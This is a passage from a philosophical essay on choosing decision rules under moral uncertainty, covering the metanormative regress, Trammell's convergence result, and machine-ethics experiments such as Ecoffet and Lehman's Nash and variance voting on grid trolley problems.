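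However, agreeing to give up independence wouldn't be enough to select a rule, because rules that violate it can disagree. In Jason's choice among three job applicants, the Borda rule selects B, the Simpson–Kramer method selects A, and the uncovered set permits all three. Equal range and equal variance, two rules for incomparable scores, also violate independence and can select different options from the same list.

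The agreement is also incomplete. Gustafsson suggests that MEC may be our best approach even if its exchange rates are partly arbitrary. This keeps independence but accepts some arbitrariness. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale over the options at hand, which lets an agent make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than an available alternative.

The second of these costs is arguably more serious, because every theory the agent finds credible condemns the inferior series of choices, but the theories needn't condemn her for picking one exchange rate over another. This favours Gustafsson's suggestion. But even if everyone accepted this reasoning, it would show only that she should use some fixed set of rates, not which set.

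### Is a privileged rule impossible or only unknown?

The argument covers only known rules, and philosophers haven't spent long looking for others. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that discussed the topic at length. The failure of so few attempts is weak evidence that nobody will succeed.

Weatherson (2014) acknowledges a similar difficulty in *Running Risks Morally*, although he thinks there is no rule to find. He chooses not to refute the proposed principles one at a time, because someone could always propose another and he would never have shown that none could work. Instead, he attacks the reasons for looking for such a principle.

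An impossibility theorem can exclude more rules than a survey of failures can, because it also covers rules that nobody has thought of. Arrow's theorem excludes every rule that uses only rankings and meets all four of his conditions. This leaves open whether some rule is privileged. If no rule can meet all four conditions, an agent can't be rationally required to use one that does. So at least one condition is not a real requirement, and the others, perhaps with some further condition, might still select a single rule.

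The theorem rules out a privileged rule only if we add that reasonable agents may differ about which condition to give up, and the theorem doesn't prove this. It also doesn't apply when the theories have comparable scores. Even if Côté is right that every account of moral uncertainty has pathological results, some of those results may be worse than others.

### What if the agent also doubts the rule?

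Weatherson considers a simple principle of moral caution: if one option might be wrong and another is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first. Suppose a diner is certain of this principle, certain that eating vegetables is permissible, and almost certain that eating meat is too. If she knows she believes all this, she can deduce that it is wrong for her to eat meat now, so she can't coherently remain almost certain that it is permissible. Anyone who is certain of the principle and knows her own mind would have to be completely certain either that eating meat is permissible or that it is wrong, which is absurd for such a hard question.

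The principle avoids this problem if it describes what is irrational instead of what is wrong, as one of Lockhart's principles does. The diner can then consistently think that eating meat is probably permissible but irrational to risk. Weatherson suspects that such a principle seems plausible only because the original one does.

Separating rationality from morality also leads to a regress. If the diner needs a rule because she doubts her moral theories, she seems to need a second rule when she doubts the first, for example when she is torn between MEC and My Favourite Theory. She may doubt the second rule too, and so on.

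In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney turns this into an argument about an agent who can reason without limit but has no special insight into moral truth. Suppose a rule applies to her only if she accepts it. If she has some credence in a rival rule that forbids her choice, she must use a higher rule to account for that doubt. But she can reasonably have some doubt at every level, so she would never be permitted to do anything, which is unacceptable. Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they accept it.

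As Tarsney notes, Weatherson takes the regress to support externalism. Weatherson points out that anyone who proposes a theory of how to act will judge some people by a standard they sincerely reject. This is as true of Sepielli's account of moral uncertainty as of Bentham's utilitarianism. If we have to judge people by a standard they may reject, that standard could simply be the true moral theory.

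### Sepielli's reply

Sepielli responds by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. He is uncertain about the names of guitar strings only in the sense that he wouldn't bet his life on them, and he can play a chord without thinking. On a banjo, he feels lost and has to work the chord out. An agent may similarly doubt a rule only in the first sense, and so be able to follow it without consulting a higher rule.

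This explains how people manage to act, but Sepielli concedes it doesn't show that they avoid being reckless. An agent who has stopped thinking about her doubts may be taking the same moral risk as before. Sepielli suggests that a leap of faith about a rule is still better than one about a moral theory, and that a leap one level higher is better again. Tarsney finds this plausible for people with limited time and attention, but not for an agent who could consider every level without using up either.

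### Trammell's convergence result

The regress would do less harm if the agent's doubts made less difference at each successive level. Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that this happens under certain conditions, which Tarsney summarises. At each level the agent has credence in only a finite number of rules, and each rule scores every option, with all scores on one scale. Each rule also compromises, meaning that if an option's scores from the level below differ, its new score is strictly between the lowest and the highest.

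Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two moral theories that share a scale. Option A scores 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, while B scores 0.38 on both. She has credence 0.6 in MEC and 0.4 in a cautious rule that averages an option's expected score with its lowest score. MEC gives A a score of 0.5, and the cautious rule gives it (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25.

She then applies both rules again, treating these two results as she treated the scores from the two theories. MEC now gives A a score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. The cautious rule gives it (0.4 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.325. If she keeps the same credence in each rule at every level, the scores continue as follows.

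| Level | A's score under MEC | A's score under the cautious rule | Do both rules favour B, which scores 0.38? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | no |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.325 | no |
| 3 | 0.370 | 0.348 | yes |
| 4 | 0.361 | 0.354 | yes |
| Limit | 0.357 | 0.357 | yes |

From the third level on, both rules favour B, so she should choose B even though she never finds out which rule is correct. If B's score were exactly equal to the limit of 5/14, the rules would disagree at every level, and only the limit would show that A and B are equally good.

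Convergence would give the agent a privileged answer even if no rule is privileged, but that answer would depend on her credences in the rules. If she had credence 0.9 in MEC and 0.1 in the cautious rule, A's score would converge to about 0.455 and she should choose A. Two people who agree completely about morality could therefore reach different verdicts, and the convergence result doesn't determine which credences in the rules are reasonable.

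### When the levels don't converge

Tarsney objects that many of the rules philosophers take seriously don't meet the conditions. My Favourite Theory doesn't compromise, because it gives each option its score on the favourite theory. My Favourite Option doesn't seem to give scores of the right kind. He also thinks that an agent with unlimited reasoning power should have some credence in infinitely many rules, in which case the scores may not converge even if every rule compromises.

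Trammell himself recognised that an unlikely rule can prevail if its scores stay fixed from level to level. Suppose that at every level an agent has credence 0.99 in MEC and 0.01 in maximin, which scores an option by its worst result. Option A scores 1 on a theory with credence 0.99 and 0 on a theory with credence 0.01. Option B scores 0.0001 on both. Maximin gives A a score of 0 at every level, so A's score under MEC falls by 1% each time. After 917 levels it is below 0.0001, and both rules favour B. This resembles fanaticism, except that the unlikely rule prevails because its score for A never changes, not because it assigns extreme stakes. If the agent also has some credence in a rule that scores options by their best result, A's lowest score stays at 0 and its highest at 1, and the levels never converge.

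A shared scale is also essential. In a 2014 case by MacAskill, an agent has credence 18/23 in a theory on which Y beats X by 1, and 5/23 in a theory on which X beats Y by 4. She also has credence 18/23 in MEC and 5/23 in a rule that takes the square root of an option's lead over the worst option before averaging. MEC gives X 20/23 and Y 18/23, so X leads by 2/23. The square-root rule gives X 10/23 and Y 18/23, so Y leads by 8/23.

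If she may rescale the results, she can multiply both leads by 23/2. X then leads by 1 with credence 18/23, and Y leads by 4 with credence 5/23. This is the original problem with X and Y swapped, so they swap back at the next level, and so on forever. Trammell replies that she can't rescale each level separately, because the scores at every level are on the original scale. He also rejects the square-root rule as incoherent because its verdicts depend on the units. These replies are reasonable for someone who accepts a universal scale, but they don't help an agent whose theories share no unit.

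### One correct rule, still to be found

Some philosophers will conclude that one rule is correct but nobody has yet established which. Tarsney's solution to the regress supports this kind of view. He holds that practical rationality means responding appropriately to one's beliefs about what there is reason to do, and that a single principle describes how. He develops the view using MEC, although he leans towards a principle based on stochastic dominance. Whichever principle is correct, it applies even to people who doubt it, so they don't need a higher rule.

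This stops the regress but doesn't determine which rule to use, because MEC, My Favourite Theory and the Borda rule could each stop it in the same way. Tarsney also acknowledges that MEC often gives no verdict without comparisons between theories, and he responds by adopting MacAskill's universal scale.

A rule can apply to everyone without being privileged. Tarsney allows that someone may be justified in rejecting the correct principle, so reasonable agents don't all have to accept it. Similarly, a mathematical conjecture may be true even though mathematicians can reasonably doubt it until someone proves it.

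### Several permissible rules

Perhaps rationality excludes some rules and lets the agent choose among the rest. MacAskill and colleagues allow that more than one option can be appropriate in a single choice. If more than one rule is acceptable too, the agent on the bridge makes no mistake whether she adopts an exchange rate that favours pushing or one that favours refusing.

This freedom must have limits. Suppose she has equal credence in two theories and counts one unit on the second as worth a quarter of a unit on the first. She accepts an option that gains 1 on the first theory and loses 2 on the second, since 1 − 0.5 is positive. She then changes her mind, counts a unit on the second theory as worth four on the first, and accepts an option that loses 2 on the first theory and gains 1 on the second, since −2 + 4 is positive. Together, the two options lose 1 on each theory. No fixed exchange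 rate would have led her to accept both. So even if several rates are permissible, she needs a reason to keep to the one she has chosen.

### Indeterminacy

It may instead be indeterminate which rule is correct. On this view, the claim that an agent ought to do something is definitely true only if every acceptable rule requires it. Otherwise the claim is neither true nor false. This differs from saying that several rules are permissible, because if the correct rule is indeterminate, the agent who pushes the man cannot say that she was definitely allowed to.

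How much guidance remains depends on which rules are acceptable. Pareto is the only test that all nine rules in the first table pass. If all nine are acceptable, the agent can be sure that she shouldn't choose an option that every theory ranks below some alternative. Pareto may be the best candidate for a privileged part of the solution, but it doesn't settle any case in which the theories conflict.

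Excluding some rules would settle more cases. Julia, the judge who faces a riot, should order a retrial under the Borda rule but convict under My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. If those last two rules aren't acceptable, the case for a retrial is much stronger. But people who disagree about which rule is correct are likely to disagree also about which rules are acceptable.

Tarsney mentions a more radical possibility, which he doesn't find promising. There might be a separate "ought" for each level of uncertainty and no overall "ought" to resolve conflicts between them. The agent could then know what she ought to do at each level and still have no answer about what to do overall.

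### Rejecting the project

Weatherson thinks agents shouldn't look for a rule at all. He compares Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser, with Martha, who is choosing between steak and tofu. Carla is nearly sure that an unlabelled bottle contains syrup, but it might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about meat and is nearly sure that eating it is permissible, and the example stipulates that she is right. Weatherson holds that Carla would do something seriously wrong by using the bottle, because she would be risking other people's lives. He denies that Martha does anything similar by ordering the steak, and admits that his view isn't particularly intuitive.

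The failures of the known rules don't establish this view, since there could be a correct rule that nobody has found. Weatherson relies instead on his claim that the two women's cases are importantly different. If he is right, even a rule that passed every test would have no authority over Martha's choice.

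## How should norms be chosen for morally uncertain agents?

If Weatherson is right, nobody needs a rule for moral uncertainty. Anyone who thinks Martha's doubts about meat should affect what she orders does need one, and has to choose it without a proof that it is correct. There are still grounds for choosing, which can narrow the options for an agent with particular theories and decisions to make, though they don't select one rule for everybody.

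### Choosing a rule for oneself

A rule should use the information an agent has and not depend on information she lacks. Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine and two patients, knows that both of her views measure welfare in the same units. If she used the Borda rule, she would ignore that knowledge. Jason, who has only three rankings of his job applicants, would have to invent numbers to use MEC.

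An agent who makes many decisions also has reason to want a rule that is safe over sequences of choices, such as MEC with a fixed exchange rate.

She can also check whether several rules agree. The table below applies six rules to Susan's choice, assuming she divides her credence equally between the view that only human welfare counts and the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's.

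| Rule | Treat Anne | Split the vial | Treat Charlotte |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | 50 | 73.5 | 50 |
| Equal range | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Equal variance | −0.34 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Nash's formula, anti-utopia point | 0 | 48.5 | 0 |
| Borda rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| My Favourite Option | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Four rules favour splitting the vial, so Susan doesn't have to decide which of them is best. But she shouldn't simply count rules, because the first three all add up weighted scores and so are likely to agree. Nash's formula multiplies gains instead, so its agreement matters more. The two rules that disagree don't use the sizes of the differences, even though Susan knows them.

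These grounds can conflict. If an agent can't compare scores across her theories, the rule that best fits her information may be equal variance over the options at hand, which is unsafe over sequences of choices. A fixed exchange rate is safe, but she would have to pick it arbitrarily. Safety over sequences matters little for a decision she will probably never repeat, but it seems to justify an arbitrary rate if she faces such choices often, as when she awards grants every month.

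### How much depends on the details

MacAskill argued in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) that moral uncertainty supports firm practical conclusions less readily than some philosophers have hoped. For example, even while moral theories remain in dispute, it seems that almost everyone should abstain from eating meat if it might be a grave wrong and abstaining is a small sacrifice. MacAskill considered such inferences too quick because moral issues interact, so an agent can't settle one while ignoring her doubts about the others. She can also reasonably compare theories in more than one way.

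Suppose a diner can buy meat from a farm where the animals have good lives. She has credence 0.9 that only humans matter, in which case buying scores +1, and 0.1 that killing animals is wrong, in which case it scores −20. The expected choiceworthiness of buying is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so under MEC she should abstain.

After considering population ethics, she moves 0.1 of her credence from the first view to a third, which holds that it is good to bring animals with good lives into existence. Farmers raise more animals when people buy more meat, so buying scores +15 on this view. The total is now 0.8 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.3, so she should buy. If she decides that a unit on the third view is worth only half as much, the total falls to −0.45 and she should abstain again.

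Moral uncertainty still matters to what she eats, but she can't defend a confident conclusion just by pointing out that one option is risky. She has to check whether the other option is also risky on some view, and whether her conclusion holds under other reasonable exchange rates.

### Choosing for someone else's agent

The designer of a machine that makes moral decisions can't leave the details vague, because the program needs numbers. The machine may also face the same kind of choice thousands of times, which makes safety over sequences of choices more important.

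A person's credences describe her own doubt, but a designer may set an agent's credences by the share of people who accept each theory, and those people may have no doubts at all. Setting them this way brings back objections that have little force for an individual. Jason wrongs nobody when he ignores a moral theory, but a designer who ignores a theory that 40% of the public accepts may wrong the people who accept it. People can also lie about their rankings when they answer a survey, a problem that doesn't arise when an individual weighs theories for herself.

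Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) ran an early experiment with morally uncertain machines in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate score for each moral theory, so the program needed a rule for combining the scores. They assumed that a designer would set the credence in each theory, using either her own beliefs or a survey of the people with a stake in the system.

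They tested their agents on trolley problems in a small grid. The trolley moves one square at each step and will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch in time to divert it towards one bystander. In a second version, two people are on the side track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track. A third version adds a "doomsday" action to the first. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology mainly counts the harm the agent causes.

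| Version | Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single and doomsday | Switch, hitting one person | −1 | −1 |
| Single and doomsday | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday only | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Switch, hitting two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |

They didn't simply use MEC because its choices depend on how each theory's scores are scaled. In the single problem, an agent under MEC switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 1/X, where X is the number of people on the track, so with five people it needs a credence above 0.2. If we multiply the deontological scores by 10, which represents the same theory equally well, it needs a credence above 0.71.

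### Two ways of voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's first alternative, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining formula. Each theory has its own program, which tries to maximize that theory's total score. At each step, the program draws on a fixed budget of votes to vote for or against every action. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total.

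Ecoffet and Lehman considered giving more credible theories larger budgets instead of multiplying their votes by their credences, but the outcome can then depend on how the designer counts theories. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, each theory's budget equals its credence, and casting v votes uses v² of a budget. Utilitarianism's program can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes for switching, and deontology's can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 against, so the agent switches. But if the designer divides deontology into two versions with credences of 0.2 each, their programs can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes together, and the agent does nothing. Multiplying votes by credences avoids this problem.

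When each trial was a single trolley problem, Nash voting ignored the stakes. The agent followed the theory with more credence whether the trolley was about to hit two people or ten, because neither program could benefit from saving votes. The agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when each trial consisted of two trolley problems in a row, with an unknown number of people in the second, because the programs could then benefit from saving votes for a more important choice.

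In the double problem, switching is the obvious compromise when the credences are close, but Nash voting essentially never selected it. Whichever program had more weight could get its favourite action. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the programs without a fixed opponent so they couldn't vote as tactically, and the agent occasionally compromised.

Their second alternative, variance voting, adapts equal variance to a series of actions. It removes tactical voting because each theory's votes are its rescaled scores. Variance voting responded to the stakes in the single problem and often compromised in the double one.

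This happens because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations that the agent meets, and X varied from 1 to 10 in training, so the theory's unit stays the same from one trial to the next. Equalizing variance over only two options would amount to majority rule. The table below shows roughly how much credence in utilitarianism an agent needs before it switches. The figures are for a single choice instead of a series of small steps, so the boundaries for the trained agents may differ.

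| People on the track | Nash voting | Variance voting | Variance voting with doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

On the same simplified calculation, an agent facing the double problem with X at 5 compromises if its credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.31 and 0.80.

The last column shows the drawback. Neither theory favours doomsday, and the agent never chose it, but its score of −300 raises the utilitarian variance, which weakens that theory's other votes. In the experiment, adding this action changed many verdicts from switching to doing nothing, while Nash voting was unaffected. A designer could delete any action that every theory condemns, but the problem would return if she gave even a little credence to a theory that favoured doomsday.

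The range of training situations matters for the same reason. The formula implies that if X varied from 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10, an agent would need a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.86, instead of 0.37, to save ten people. The designer's choice of training cases therefore serves as a measure over possible options, even if she doesn't think of it as a moral choice.

### Acting step by step

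A machine that acts in small steps can also fail in ways that a single choice doesn't reveal. In another version of the problem, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Lying without pushing is pointless according to utilitarianism and worse than doing nothing according to deontology. Yet agents trained with a standard method often lied and then didn't push. The method estimated the value of lying as if utilitarianism would also decide the next step, but deontology decided it instead. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by estimating each action's value from what the agent would actually do next.

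Another difficulty is that an agent's choices affect which situations it meets, and those situations affect the variances. In one constructed case, two theories have equal credence and favour different first moves. If the agent makes the move that the first theory disfavours, the average variances are 1,252 on that theory and 1,300 on the other. The first theory then has slightly more weight, so the agent switches to the other move. Because the case is symmetrical, that move gives the second theory more weight, so the agent switches back and never settles on either move.

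Choosing a theory by lot at each step would avoid some of these problems, but it is dangerous for a machine. Suppose an agent has credence 0.001 in a theory opposed to all technology, under which it should shut down the internet forever. If it draws lots at every step, it has about a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps. Drawing only once would reduce the risk, but many teams may deploy agents, and each agent would make its own draw.

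Rather than recommending one algorithm, Ecoffet and Lehman hypothesise that impossibility results such as Arrow's imply a spectrum of plausible ones, and that the best choice may depend on the theories and the setting. Their hypothesis is consistent with there being no privileged rule, but their experiments can't establish that there is none. They tested two main algorithms on toy problems, with one training run for each variant. When a run was unstable, they chose the result that seemed to represent it best. They also mention that one could instead assume a common scale exists but is hard to find, and infer it from people's judgements about cases.

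### Ranking theories instead of weighting them

A designer could avoid credences by asking people to rank the theories by priority. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), the people who must approve a system before deployment, such as owners, regulators or those it affects, choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed. The machine then looks for the best plan over a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

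The main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits the two hours until a new supply arrives, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. With each death scored at −10, waiting has an expected score of −8.4 and stealing −5. Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing, while a second theory forbids it absolutely.

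If one theory has priority, the machine follows it. If the theories are tied, it uses a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against a plan if, on some theory, another plan could have led to a better outcome and was expected to do better. The machine chooses the plan least likely to lead to an outcome that counts against it. If we compare only waiting and stealing, waiting has a 0.84 chance of an outcome that counts against it under utilitarianism, while stealing breaks the law in every outcome, so the machine lets Hal wait.

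This procedure needs no exchange rate, but it ignores how bad the regrettable outcomes are. The chance would still be 0.84 if each death scored −1,000. The ranking also forces people who find one theory slightly more credible to either treat the theories as tied or give that theory complete priority. Kolker and colleagues found that this choice mattered in a larger version of the case. The plan had expected scores of −8.9 for Hal and −1.1 for Carla when their interests had equal priority, and −10.2 and 0 when Carla's came first.

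### Whose credences?

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three language models to judge actions by utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined the results using a version of MEC with rescaled scores. They gave the theories equal weight because a survey of philosophers found roughly equal support for them, with 32% favouring consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics.

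Philosophers have at least studied the theories, but it isn't obvious that their opinions should govern machines that affect everyone. The survey also settled less than it seems to, because a weight of one third for utilitarianism means little if the models' scores don't represent utilitarianism. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the training examples came from crowdworkers, who judged "utilitarian" cases by the well-being of the person described and not of everyone affected.

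In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) start from the share of a population that endorses each moral theory, but argue that a machine should adjust these shares to its circumstances, because people usually state their moral preferences about simplified cases. For example, a small robot in a burning hospital may be unable to predict the distant effects of its actions, so it should perhaps rely less on a theory that depends on such predictions.

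In their example, the robot can save a patient in the right room or a large supply of scarce insulin in the left room. Two theories have initial credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and both rank saving the insulin higher.

| Theory | Left room: score | Left room: adjusted credence | Right room: score | Right room: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
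| Weighted total | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

The second theory uses a simple rule about saving lives in the right room but relies on predicted consequences in the left one. The robot therefore trusts the theory much more about the right room and goes there, although under both theories it should go left. This violates the Pareto condition, which all nine rules compared earlier satisfy.

Szabo and Modgil argue that the violation isn't necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit a higher share of women than men in every department and still admit a lower share overall, because women apply more often to departments that are hard to enter. The comparison explains how the result arises, but it doesn't show that the robot should act on it. Using different credences for different options also makes the result depend on where each theory sets its zero point.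 If we add 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, its recommendation stays the same, but the totals become 8.2 for the left room and 3.9 for the right, so the robot goes left.

It seems better to include unreliable predictions in each theory's expected scores and keep the credences fixed. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to adjust credences in the ways they describe.

They also suggest that a user could shape the credences in conversation. An assistant planning a holiday might remind Sally that she usually prioritizes value for money, and she might reply that carbon emissions matter more this time. This suits a decision that mostly concerns Sally, but it would be a poor way to set an ambulance service's credences.

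### Does asking the public avoid the moral choice?

Designers can train a machine on people's judgements and combine those judgements, instead of giving it moral theories. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, should guide how AI systems handle conflicting human feedback. This approach is attractive partly because designers don't have to say which moral theory is true.

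Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that aggregating moral judgements still leaves a moral choice to make, because someone has to decide whose judgements count, how to measure and weigh them, and which procedure to use. In their example, a program must decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical record. Leaving it up has one consideration against it and two in its favour, which are the photograph's historical importance and its place in the public domain. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, the program must leave the photograph up. If a single unfavourable consideration rules an option out, neither option is permissible.

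The argument convincingly shows that a vote isn't morally neutral, but not that it is a bad way to choose. People who will never agree about utilitarianism may still agree on a fair procedure, and Baum and Slavkovik don't reject such procedures. They make an easily missed moral choice themselves when they define the combined view of a morally uncertain agent as a probability-weighted sum. This is MEC, and it assumes a common scale, though they allow that other approaches may exist.

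They also argue that some decisions shouldn't be put to a vote. Someone who objects to nudity may want her phone to block such images whatever other users think, and a doctor may need the power to overrule a machine that sorts patients. Who is allowed to set the credences would then depend on whom the machine affects. The user would set them for a personal device, and some accountable body would set them for a self-driving car.

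### What should designers disclose?

Baum and Slavkovik call for systems whose decisions people can challenge, revise and trace to explicit moral justifications. The case for such systems is stronger when no rule is privileged, because a designer can't defend her choice of rule by saying that any reasonable person would have made it. The trolley experiments suggest that she would have to disclose more than the rule and the credences, since the scores and the range of training cases can change the verdict just as easily.

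Ecoffet and Lehman published their code but don't discuss what designers owe to the people their agents affect. They trained their agents with many different credences, so a designer can revise the credences later without retraining the agent. Takeshita and colleagues point out that when each theory has its own model, people can check whether that model's verdicts fit the theory.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that "it maximized the reward" is not a real justification for what a machine did. A good explanation would cite the considerations for and against the action, as when someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner because a child is drowning. They use "metanormative theory" to mean the study of concepts such as right, good and reason, rather than rules for moral uncertainty, and they don't discuss who should set credences.

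Knoks and Slavkovik also think we can call a learning agent's behaviour moral only if the agent has a distinct moral standard to meet. One experiment taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, using rewards that combined game points with penalties for eating them. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this mixture leaves no principled basis for calling any of the program's behaviour moral. They prefer designs with several separate moral scores, but criticise one that always gives those scores the same order of priority, because keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare in one case and less in another.

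Variance voting keeps the theories' scores separate, so a designer could report how much each theory contributed to a decision. The person on the side track would then learn that utilitarianism outweighed deontology, but not why the designer gave utilitarianism that much weight.
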